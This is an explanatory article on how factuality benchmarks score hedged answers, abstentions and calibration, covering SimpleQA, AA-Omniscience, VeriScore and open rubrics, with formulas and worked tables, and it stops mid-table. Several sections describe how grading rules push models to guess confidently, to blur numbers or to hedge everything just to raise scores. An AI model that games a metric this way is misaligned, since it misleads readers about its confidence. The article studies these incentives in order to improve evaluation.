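# Scoring hedged and uncertainty-qualified claims in factuality evaluation

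## Hedged claims and how factual accuracy is scored

Factuality evaluation tests whether what language models write is true. Researchers ask a model questions, compare its replies with a trusted answer or with evidence from a source such as Wikipedia, and score the result. Most replies are easy to score, but those containing a hedge are harder. A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "I think", "possibly" or "about 60% sure", that marks a claim as uncertain. If a hedged claim is false, the scorer has to decide how far to excuse the error because of the hedge.

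Take a question from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. On which US television station did the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debut? The answer is KVOS-TV. A model might reply in any of five ways:

- "It debuted on KVOS-TV." (flat and right)
- "It debuted on KING-TV." (flat and wrong)
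- "I think it debuted on KVOS-TV, but I'm not sure." (hedged and right)
- "I think it debuted on KING-TV, but I'm not sure." (hedged and wrong)
- "I don't know." (an abstention)

A flat claim carries no hedge, a hedged claim gives a specific answer but marks it as uncertain, and an abstention gives no answer. There is little dispute about how to score the flat replies and the abstention, or about giving credit for the hedged mention of KVOS-TV. The hedged mention of KING-TV is harder to score because it gives the reader a false station, unlike "I don't know", but also warns the reader, unlike the flat wrong answer.

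A scorer can treat a hedged answer that names the wrong station in four ways. The strictest is to count it as an error, as SimpleQA does. The grading prompt in *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of questions about the physics in videos, similarly counts a model as having answered rather than abstained if it voices doubt but still commits to an answer such as "left".

A scorer can also treat a hedged claim as a partial error. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026), a study of systems that answer from partly unreliable documents, gives a whole answer 0.25 when the judge labels it "uncertain", because a hedged answer still tells the reader something about the question. It gives no credit to a single claim labelled "uncertain", because there the label means that the evidence could not settle whether the claim was true.

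The remaining options are to count the reply as an abstention or to treat it as making no claim and exclude it from the count. Some scorers use another category instead. *REIN* (2026), which trains models to abstain, classifies any reply that mixes an abstention with an answer as "invalid", along with empty and unreadable output.

### Short answers and their measures

In short-answer evaluations, each question has one reference answer, and the grader only has to compare the model's answer with it. The two main measures are accuracy, the share of all questions the model answers correctly, and attempted accuracy, the share it answers correctly among those it attempts.

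Accuracy and attempted accuracy can rank models in opposite orders. In the 2024 results of Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and left only 1% unattempted, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and left 35% unattempted. GPT-4o scores higher on accuracy, but Claude scores higher on attempted accuracy, by 44.5% to 38.0%. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) recommends tracking both, since a model that refuses every question it is not certain about can avoid all errors but is of little use.

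Abstention can also be measured separately. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centric models, gives the share of non-correct replies in which the model abstains. Applied to the 2024 figures, this measure is about 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and under 2% for GPT-4o, which nearly always guessed when it lacked the answer.

All these numbers depend on how hedged answers are scored. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It answers 60 without hedging (50 correctly and 10 incorrectly), hedges on 30 (15 correctly and 15 incorrectly), and abstains on 10.

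| How the scorer treats hedged replies | Accuracy | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A false one is an error | 65% (65 of 100) | 72% (65 of 90) |
| A false one is half an error | 65% (65 of 100) | 79% (65 of 82.5) |
| All are abstentions | 50% (50 of 100) | 83% (50 of 60) |
| All are no claim | 71% (50 of 70) | 83% (50 of 60) |

Every row of the table covers the same replies. Abstentions count toward the total number of questions and so lower accuracy, whereas replies treated as making "no claim" are excluded from that total. A more generous scorer could count hedged correct answers as correct and hedged false answers as abstentions. Accuracy would then be 65% and attempted accuracy 87%, both higher than in any row of the table.

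### Long answers and their measures

A biography or an explanation has no single reference answer, and it usually mixes true and false statements. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) therefore splits a long answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each claim against Wikipedia. Precision is the share of claims that the source supports. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 claims each, and their precision was 58%. The calculation excluded replies in which the model abstained.

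Hedges often cover only part of a long answer. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) gives the example of a reply that states flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician, then adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". A scorer who wants to treat the two claims differently has to keep the hedge attached to the second.

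Precision alone rewards saying less, as Min and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that writes three safe sentences can score higher than one that writes thirty useful ones. Recall corrects for this by measuring how much of what belongs in the answer is there. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets a target number of claims, K, for each type of task, equal to the median number across all the models' answers. It defines recall as the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1, and combines precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean. With 20 claims, 15 of them supported, and a K of 30, precision is 75%, recall is 50% and F1 is 60%. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) instead draws up a list of relevant facts from retrieved documents and counts how many of them the answer covers, so the target no longer depends on how much the tested models write.

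The extractor that Song and colleagues built uses the "no claim" option to skip advice, fiction and subjective opinion, and keeps only statements that evidence could plausibly prove true or false. If an extractor treated "I think" as a sign of opinion, a false claim after those words would never reach the checking stage. Removing two hedged false claims from the 20 in the example raises precision from 75% to 83%, though the reader sees the same text.

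Some long-answer tests do reward caution, but of another sort. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) presents GAMUT, a benchmark that checks an answer against a list of required points. For each point a judge decides whether the answer meets it (M), partially meets it (P), misses it (S) or contradicts it (C). The score for a group of points is

(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C).

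An answer that meets six points and leaves out four scores 0.6. One that meets the same six and gets the other four wrong scores about −0.14, so errors lower the score much more than omissions. But none of the four verdicts is meant for a false statement hedged with "possibly", and the judge still has to choose one.

### Calibration and discrimination

The measures so far assess whether claims are true. Two others evaluate the stated confidence. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a weather forecaster, an example that goes back to the statistician A. P. Dawid. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. Similarly, if a calibrated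 language model labels 100 claims "60% sure", about 60 should be true.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates true claims from false ones, and calibration does not guarantee it. Yona and colleagues point out that a model which assigns 60% confidence to every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Suppose a second model is also right on 60 of 100 answers, but assigns 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. Both models are calibrated, but only the second one's confidence helps a reader decide which answers to check.

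A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The first model gets 0.5, which is chance level, and the second gets about 0.81. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, values for realistic factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85.

Hedges in ordinary words can also discriminate between right and wrong answers. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a system built on the Qwen language model was right 79.9% of the time when it wrote that it was confident or certain, 41.7% when it wrote "I believe" or "likely", and 28.3% when it wrote "not sure" or "possibly". Accuracy fell with stated confidence, as it should. Calibration is harder to judge because "likely" has no agreed probability to compare with 41.7%, so the study reports only the order of the three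 groups. Coverage was also poor, since two thirds of the answers had no such words. Those answers were right 58.7% of the time.

Calibration can only be measured on answers that make a claim. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) describes a test in which fourteen models were told to report a confidence of 0 whenever they gave no substantive answer. Depending on the model, between 6.9% and 79.6% of abstentions were followed by exactly 0. Some models gave figures like 0.95 instead, which plausibly expressed confidence in the decision to abstain. The study therefore computes calibration on substantive answers only. That is sensible, but it means that a scorer who counts hedged claims as abstentions also removes them from the calibration figures, even though these are the claims on which the model expressed doubt.

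### Kinds of hedge

Hedging covers several different things, which need different checks. In *You Should Probably Read This*, Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024) trace the concept to the linguist George Lakoff and list modal verbs such as "might", phrases such as "I think", and "weasel words" such as "some believe". They note that these words do not always signal doubt. Even detecting uncertain sentences is difficult. Their best system, a small neural network, reached an F1 of about 70% on sentences from Wikipedia.

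The scoring problem is clearest when speakers hedge about their own knowledge. "I think it debuted on KING-TV" names one station and expresses weak confidence, so a scorer can check each separately. Yona and colleagues distinguish a model that does not recall a fact from one that cannot tell what the question means, and they want the wording to show which is the cause of the doubt. An answer can also express doubt without a hedging phrase, as in "either KVOS-TV or KING-TV".

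Vagueness differs from hedging because it loosens the claim itself, and a speaker can be quite sure of a loose claim. "Around 100 people attended" is right if 104 came and wrong if 400 did. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. The second is less informative but more likely to be true. Yona and colleagues tested vagueness and hedging separately, using one prompt to request a coarser answer and another to request a hedge.

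Hedges like "reportedly" attribute a claim to someone else. Read literally, "The series reportedly debuted on KING-TV" is true if such reports exist, even if the series debuted on another station. A scorer has to choose whether to check that the reports exist or that the series debuted on KING-TV. The prompt for collecting hedges in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) excludes phrases that mention historical records or biographical accounts, because they are too specific to their context to express doubt about other subjects.

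When an outcome depends on real chance, the uncertainty lies in the world. A forecaster with all the available data may still say that it may rain tomorrow, and a dry day does not make that forecast false. It would be a mistake to score the forecast against a single outcome, because only a long run of such forecasts shows whether they are any good.

General disclaimers such as "please verify important information" apply equally to the true and false claims in an answer. Their discrimination is therefore zero, and there is little reason for them to change any one claim's score.

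### Why the choice of rule matters

Developers use test scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, so a scoring rule shapes how later models write. Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring by accuracy encourages models to guess in this way. Under plain accuracy, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstains more and makes far fewer errors. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in their 2025 preprint, nine marked answers only as right or wrong.

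Scoring abstentions separately fixes part of this, but a reply that begins "I would guess" still has no category of its own. Kalai and colleagues (2026) concede this and call for tests that can handle linguistic calibration, the match between the confidence a claim's wording conveys and how often such claims are right.

The way hedged claims are scored determines a model's incentive to hedge. If a false claim counts as an error however the model words it, adding "I think" doesn't change the score, so training on that score doesn't teach the model when to hedge. If every hedged reply counts as an abstention, a correct answer loses its point when the model adds "I think", so flat statements score better. If only false hedged replies count as abstentions, hedging removes the penalty for false claims without reducing the credit for true ones, so the best policy is to hedge everything.

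## How short-answer tests grade a hedged answer

Many short-answer tests use SimpleQA's rules for grading hedged answers. Wei and colleagues published its grading prompt in 2024, and other researchers still copy it, sometimes word for word. A ChatGPT model reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, then assigns one of three grades. A reply is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and contradicts no part of it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, "even if the contradiction is hedged". Any other reply is "not attempted", including "I don't know" and replies that leave out part of the answer but don't contradict it.

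### SimpleQA's rule

Most examples in the prompt are about the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha. The reply "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" counts as correct, but "It may be the case that Obama's child is named James" counts as incorrect, even though the reply also recommends checking a more current source.

In a second set of examples, the question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. The reply "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" counts as incorrect. A reply that names Weghorst and adds "I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" gets the same grade, even though it hedges only the wrong name.

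Under these rules, adding "I think" to a specific answer never changes the score. Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right, and the test gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts L points for an incorrect one. Without the hedge, the answer scores p − (1 − p)L points on average. The hedged answer is graded correct or incorrect in the same cases, so its average score is the same. This holds for any L, including L = 0, where the score is plain accuracy.

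Some other cautious wordings do change the grade. The bare reply "Malia" is incorrect, but a reply that gives Malia's name and admits to not knowing the other child's is not attempted. Approximating a number can also change the grade. For a paper with 120k citations, "100k" is incorrect, while "around 100k" and "more than 50k" are not attempted because they neither confirm nor contradict the reference. So a model that is unsure of 100k can avoid an error by writing "around 100k", but not by writing "I think it's 100k". Training on this score would teach a model to blur numbers, but not when to admit doubt. The prompt has no example of "around 120k", so the grader has no guidance on whether an approximation of the right number counts as correct.

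Wei and colleagues studied confidence in a separate run that did not affect the SimpleQA score. They asked each model for its best guess and a confidence between 0% and 100%, and found that the models consistently overstated their confidence.

They also read 300 graded replies, 100 from each category, and disagreed with the grader on only two. This suggests the grader is reliable on ordinary replies, but a check of this size could miss errors on hedged replies if the sample included few of them.

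### The F-score and the abstention threshold

If hedging cannot affect the score, the only decision left to the model is whether to answer at all. How sure it should be before answering depends on the metric. Wei and colleagues summarize SimpleQA results with an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy. With c correct answers, i incorrect answers and n questions not attempted, it works out as

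F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

Wei and colleagues point out a loophole in the F-score that they credit to Adam Kalai. A model that is more than 50% sure of an answer always raises its expected score by giving it. In fact, a guess raises the expected score whenever its probability of being right, p, is above F/2, where F is the model's current F-score. This is because answering a question instead of skipping it adds 1 to the score's denominator and an average of 2p to its numerator, which raises the fraction if 2p is greater than F. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4% in the 2024 results, so any further guess with more than a 19% chance of being right would have raised its expected score.

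Wei and colleagues offer a second metric without this loophole. A correct answer is worth 1 point, a question not attempted is worth 0, and an incorrect answer costs a fixed penalty L. Answering beats abstaining when

p − (1 − p)L > 0, which is the same as p > L / (1 + L).

The abstention threshold is therefore t = L/(1 + L). With no penalty, the threshold is zero and a guess can only help. A penalty of 1 point sets it at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Wei and colleagues note that at L = 9 a model must be right on at least 90% of the questions it attempts to score above zero, and none of the models they tested came close.

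The size of the penalty can completely change the order of the models. The last two columns of this table show scores, in points per 100 questions, after applying penalties of 1 and 9 to the published 2024 results.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | F-score | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 44.8 | −5.4 | −390 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 38.4 | −22.6 | −509 |
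| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 35.0 | −7.2 | −296 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 75.0% | 19.3% | 9.2 | −13.6 | −168 |

GPT-4o comes second on the F-score and last under either penalty. At L = 9, the best of the four is Claude 3 Sonnet, which answered fewer than 6% of the questions correctly but did not answer three quarters of them. A model that never answered would score zero and beat all four. Nobody had told these models about a penalty, so the last two columns show how their existing behavior would score, not how they would behave if they knew errors were penalized.

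A penalty for wrong answers makes models more careful about answering, but it still scores a hedged answer the same as an unhedged one. If a model is 40% sure that the series in the earlier example debuted on KVOS-TV, then at L = 1 both "KVOS-TV" and "I think it was KVOS-TV, but I'm not sure" score −0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. The model therefore scores best by leaving out its guess, even though a reader who could look up the station might have found it useful.

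### How the rule has changed since 2024

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google revised the prompt in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), which also cut the original 4,326 questions to 1,000, removing duplicates and wrong reference answers. To find replies that were graded inconsistently, they ran the grader ten times on each reply with high randomness, then read the replies on which the ten grades disagreed most. Soft refusals and hedges were one recurring cause of disagreement. Asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, one model replied that the show never gives an exact number but makes clear that it was a very long time. The reference answer was 7, and the grades were inconsistent on whether the model had attempted the question.

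The revised prompt still grades a hedged statement as incorrect if it commits to a wrong answer, but it treats lists of candidates differently. A reply that wavers between Malia and Sasha, Malia and Jackie, and Joey and Malia is incorrect under the original prompt but counts as not attempted under the revised one, because it never commits to one of the pairs. If a reply settles on one candidate as the most likely, the grader marks that candidate and ignores the others. Haas and colleagues wanted to ensure that a model gains nothing by listing several guesses.

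The change achieved its aim, but it also makes listing several answers safer. "Either KVOS-TV or KING-TV" could previously be graded as wrong and now counts as an abstention. If the model adds "probably KING-TV", the answer is graded as wrong again. This creates an incentive to avoid errors by leaving out the one phrase that would show the reader which station the model favors.

The old prompt graded numbers by a general instruction about significant figures, so 115k and 124k both matched a reference of 120k. Haas and colleagues instead wrote an acceptable range into each numeric reference answer, which in this example is 118k to 122k. They required exact matches for small counts and allowed about 1% either way for medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones. An answer of "around 100k" is still graded as not attempted.

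The results table in *SimpleQA Verified* uses the label "Hedged" for the share of questions a model did not attempt. The label can mislead, because a reply that says "I think" still counts as an attempt if it commits to an answer. Claude Opus 4's 64.5% in that column means that it mostly declined to answer. When it did answer, it was right 54.1% of the time, close to the 55.9% of the top-ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its F-score was 28.3 against Gemini's 55.6. If it had guessed on every question it left unanswered and got one in five of those right, its F-score would have risen to about 32, while its accuracy on attempted questions would have fallen to about 32.

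The same usage appears in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of four factuality tests from Google. One of them, FACTS Parametric, asks 2,104 short questions that models must answer from memory. It follows SimpleQA's grading scheme with slightly different examples, and reports the not-attempted share as a "hedging rate". OpenAI's o3 has higher accuracy than GPT-5 (57.0% to 55.7%), but GPT-5 has a higher hedging rate (13.3% to 1.9%) and higher attempted accuracy (64.3% to 58.2%). Cheng and colleagues conclude that accuracy favors guessing while attempted accuracy encourages hedging. Attempted accuracy encourages hedging only if "hedging" means abstaining, because adding "I think" to an answer does not raise a model's attempted accuracy.

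FACTS Parametric also has a fourth label, "unknown", which the grader uses when it cannot tell whether the reply and the reference agree. The label does not record the model's own uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues found that it improved the grader's accuracy. They also have Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each reply three times and average the grades, so a borderline hedged reply can score between right and wrong. This intermediate score comes from the grader's inconsistency; it is not partial credit and does not reflect the model's confidence.

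### AA-Omniscience and its penalty

The best-known test with a built-in penalty is AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A Gemini model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. "I'm not certain of the exact value without checking a reliable source or table" counts as not attempted, a label that applies only when the tested model gives no answer.

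The answer "I think it's 28.0, but I'm not sure" is therefore graded incorrect, as in SimpleQA. The label "partially correct" is for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough, so a model can reduce its risk of being graded incorrect by rounding, but not by expressing doubt.

The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a),

where c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. This is the penalty score with L = 1, so the abstention threshold is 50%. In the 2025 results only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. A model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but consider it rare in practice, since the most cautious model they tested still attempted 42% of the questions.

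They also report a hallucination rate, i / (p + i + a), which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer fully correctly. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a rate of 26%. Those figures put Haiku at about −6 on the index and GPT-5 at about −10, though GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly.

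The hallucination rate is unsuitable as a target by itself because it gets worse whenever a model answers a question instead of abstaining, even if the answer is correct. Suppose a model gives 50 correct answers and 10 incorrect ones and abstains on 40 questions. Its rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 20%. If it then correctly answers 10 of the 40 questions it had skipped, the rate rises to 10 out of 40, or 25%.

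Hallucination rates have since fallen substantially. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, which covers version 1.1 of the test, lists Gemini 4 Argon as lowest at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. So when Argon lacks the full answer, it almost always abstains or gives a partial answer. The headline figure is now the Net Score, which again runs from −100 to 100 and does not penalize refusals.

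Artificial Analysis also counts the test in its overall model ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of version 5.0, and the non-hallucination rate (the reverse of the hallucination rate) makes up another 5%. If the two parts are added with those weights, a model with 40% accuracy and a 30% hallucination rate gains on average by answering when it is more than about 53% sure. The original index has a similar threshold of 50%, so the ranking rewards roughly the same degree of caution.

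None of this gives models a reason to hedge, and the instructions leave little room for it. In a sample question from *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of whether models can predict their own performance, the model must give "JUST the answer no explanation" and make it clear if it does not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A hedged answer fits neither instruction well, so a model that follows them will either name an answer or decline.

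### Copies and departures

SimpleQA's grading wording is now used well beyond the test itself. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses the original hedging rule to grade both SimpleQA and NQ-Open, an older set of questions that people had typed into Google. The grader disregards hedges, which suits a study of verbal uncertainty. To find out whether "probably" goes with right answers more often than "possibly", researchers first need a verdict on each answer that does not depend on either word. Strict grading is suitable when confidence is measured separately, but most leaderboards have no separate measure of it.

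*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026), on combining models trained separately by reinforcement learning, also uses the revised version. It reproduces the worked examples from *SimpleQA Verified* verbatim and gives them to an open model, Qwen3-32B, for grading. Manual checks of random samples found no systematic grading errors.

Shortened copies of the SimpleQA grading prompt can lose the rule that hedged wrong answers are incorrect. The version in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing information from a context in a model's parameters, is only a few lines long and omits the rule. A reply counts as not attempted if it admits ignorance, refuses, or "is too vague to make a factual claim", and the accompanying description of the label says it includes "uncertainty". A grader could reasonably label "I think it debuted on KING-TV, but I'm not sure" either incorrect or not attempted.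 If the tested models hedge often, scores from this prompt are hard to compare with published SimpleQA results, because attempted accuracy rises each time the grader counts a false hedged reply as not attempted.

Some graders treat hedges differently by design. The best-known early example is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021. Its 817 questions invite common misconceptions, and an answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes. Because a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by repeating that reply, Lin, Hilton and Evans also measured how informative the answers were and reported how many were both truthful and informative. SimpleQA also separates truthfulness from informativeness, but it gives abstentions their own label instead of counting them as truthful.

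*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), an audit of how context sways automatic graders, includes a judge prompt close in spirit to TruthfulQA. The judge rates truthfulness from 1 to 5 and gives high ratings to answers that express "appropriate uncertainty" or decline to assert a popular misconception. It must not mark down a correct answer for being hedged or reward a falsehood stated with confidence. These instructions cover correct answers, hedged or not, and confident falsehoods. The rating of a hedged falsehood depends on whether the judge finds the uncertainty appropriate, and the prompt offers no test for that.

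Unlike SimpleQA, *EmbGen* (Lenin, Nicastro and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training small models for specialized subjects, marks down hedges on true answers. Its grader rates factual accuracy as strong, adequate or weak. Under the grading prompt, a reply that hedges a definite reference answer with "maybe", "likely" or "seems" is imprecise and typically earns "adequate". The main metric, Binary Accuracy, accepts only replies whose factual accuracy is rated strong. It would probably give no credit to "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure", which gets full marks in SimpleQA.

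An unhedged answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, provided it is complete. A hedged answer earns about zero if it is right, because it is only adequate, and zero if it is wrong. An abstention also earns zero, since the prompt rules out a strong rating for replies that make no checkable claim. A model therefore scores best by answering every question without hedging, however weak its guess. This scoring may be acceptable for checking whether a small model has absorbed a set of documents, which is what Lenin and colleagues wanted to know, but it would be a poor training signal for a model that talks to customers.

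Graders also differ in how they treat approximate numbers. In the GAMUT benchmark from *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, "around 270" cubic inches fully meets a requirement to give an engine's displacement as 269, because the rounding does not mislead the reader. Vaguer approximations only partially meet a requirement, as does "PhD in History" when the rubric requires a doctorate in British and American naval history. A GAMUT grade thus depends on how close the approximation is, whereas the SimpleQA prompt puts "around 100k" and the much looser "more than 50k" in the same category.

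### Stating the penalty in the question

A model can reliably follow an abstention threshold only if it has been given one. SimpleQA's questions do not specify how errors affect the score, and AA-Omniscience's instructions specify that an error is worse than an abstention but not by how much. A model that is 60% confident should answer if the penalty for an error is 1 point and abstain if it is 3.

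In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which put the scoring rule in the question itself. The added instruction is to answer only if more than t confident, since a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. With this penalty, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence exceeds t. At t = 75%, a mistake loses 3 points. The tester can repeat the questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises. A model that behaves the same way at 50% and 90% is ignoring either the instruction or its own uncertainty.

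The proposal assumes that a model can always abstain. In a summary for OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy can never reach 100%, because some questions can't be answered, but that models can still avoid hallucinating because they "can abstain when uncertain".

In results from *SimpleQA Verified*, a small penalty for wrong answers would reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's o4-mini got 23.0% of the questions right and 73.5% wrong, while GPT-5 mini got 17.3% right and 23.1% wrong and left the rest unanswered. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, but GPT-5 mini overtakes it once the penalty exceeds about 0.11 points per wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of only 10%. With a penalty of one point (L = 1), o4-mini scores about −50 and GPT-5 mini about −6. If the questions had stated the penalty, o4-mini might have guessed less.

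An open rubric also lets each test set its own value of L and tell the model what it is. No single value suits every use, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong television station. A model that follows the instruction can adapt to each test's value without retraining.

Open rubrics do not change how a hedged answer is scored. If t is 75% and the model is 60% sure of KVOS-TV, it should write "I don't know", although "I would guess KVOS-TV" would tell the reader more. If it writes the guess, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, the same as for a flat answer. Scoring the two differently would require either partial credit or a rule that counts only confident errors.

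## What happens to hedges when a long answer is split into claims

In a short-answer test, the grader reads the whole reply, including any hedge. In most long-answer tests, a language model first splits the answer into atomic claims, and a separate step then checks those claims without the original text. If the model leaves out "possibly", the checking step has no record that the answer contained it.

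### Extraction, evidence search and verification

Current methods follow FActScore's procedure of extracting claims, searching for evidence and verifying the claims. The extraction step is designed for biographies, where nearly every sentence states facts.

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It keeps FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged, then adds one step that rewrites vague references such as pronouns and another that removes claims irrelevant to the question.

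VeriScore, which Song and colleagues also released in 2024, does all of this in a single extraction step. For each sentence, the extractor receives the question, up to three earlier sentences and one later sentence, so it can replace "he" with a name. Each claim is then used as a Google query, and the verifier is given the titles and snippets of up to ten results.

Song and colleagues first tried three labels for verification: supported, contradicted and inconclusive. Their annotators labelled 320 claims and found 55% supported, 42% inconclusive and only 2.8% (nine claims) contradicted. Claims were usually inconclusive because the search results didn't mention some part of them. Since contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims under one label, "unsupported".

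For an answer with C claims, S of them supported, VeriScore's precision, recall and F1 are

P = S / C, R = min(S / K, 1), F1@K = 2PR / (P + R),

with F1 set to zero if S is zero. A model's VeriScore for a type of task is its average F1@K. The target number of claims, K, ranged from 11 for everyday ChatGPT conversations to 32 for a set of encyclopedic questions. C, S and K all count extracted claims, so the extractor's treatment of hedges can change every part of the formula.

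### Hedges in the extraction instructions

VeriScore's extractor has to leave out advice, fiction, opinions, personal experiences and hypotheticals. Its instructions give "would be" and the subjunctive as examples of hypotheticals, but do not mention "may", "possibly" or "I think". The extractor therefore has no rule for whether "I think it debuted on KING-TV" is an opinion or "it may have debuted on KING-TV" is a hypothetical. Strictly speaking, neither is, because both concern a past event that anyone can look up, but both resemble sentences the extractor has to skip.

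One worked example in the prompt contains "might". The sentence quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett as saying "you can't get your youth back" and adds that NBA history might have been different if he had been able to apply his talents elsewhere. The example's correct output is the quotation alone. Leaving out the counterfactual is reasonable, since no source can establish what would have happened. But an extractor that learned to avoid the word "might", and not just counterfactuals, would also skip "it might have debuted on KING-TV".

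FActScore and SAFE have no such filter at the extraction step. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted even "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV" as claims to check. These systems are therefore more likely to extract a claim from a hedged statement, though the claim may lose the hedge. SAFE can still drop the claim at its relevance check. In Song and colleagues' test of SAFE's extraction on five texts, this check removed 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of those removed were relevant.

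Human annotators preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. But they were choosing the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, so the result does not show which method handles hedges better.

### Three outcomes for one hedged sentence

Suppose a long answer about Canadian television includes the sentence "*To Serve and Protect* possibly debuted on KING-TV". The correct station, as in the earlier example, is KVOS-TV.

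The extractor might drop the hedge and write "*To Serve and Protect* debuted on KING-TV". The verifier finds no support for this, so the claim counts as an error. This has the same effect as SimpleQA's strict grading, but it is a side effect of how the extractor shortened the sentence.

Dropping the hedge is reasonable if it expresses only the writer's own doubt, but not if the evidence itself is uncertain. For example, "The drug may reduce the risk of stroke" can be an accurate summary of mixed trial results. An extractor that shortens it to "The drug reduces the risk of stroke" turns a true statement into a false one, and the tested model loses credit for it.

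If the extractor keeps the hedge, the claim becomes "*To Serve and Protect* possibly debuted on KING-TV". Taken literally, this is almost impossible to refute. A web page that names KVOS-TV shows where the series debuted, but not that KING-TV was an unreasonable guess. VeriScore, though, counts a claim against the model whenever it lacks support, even if nothing contradicts it. The result depends on how the verifier interprets "possibly". It could ignore the word and reject the claim, accept the claim because almost anything is possible, or reject it because no page discusses the possibility.

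Even people disagree about such words. One claim in the VeriScore study was that eye color and intelligence are among the traits that "can be chosen". Two annotators considered it supported, but the third chose "inconclusive" because the search results said only that people potentially "could" choose them.

The extractor might also discard the sentence and return "No verifiable claim." The model then isn't penalized for the false station, but it would also get no credit for the correct "possibly debuted on KVOS-TV," because the extractor would discard that too.

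### Ten claims under each treatment

Suppose an answer contains ten claims, six unhedged and four hedged. Five of the unhedged claims and two of the hedged claims are true. The table shows the score for each treatment of the hedged claims, assuming the verifier judges all bare claims correctly.

| Treatment of the four hedged claims | Supported claims | Precision | F1@K if K = 5 | F1@K if K = 10 |
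|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge dropped, bare claim checked | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
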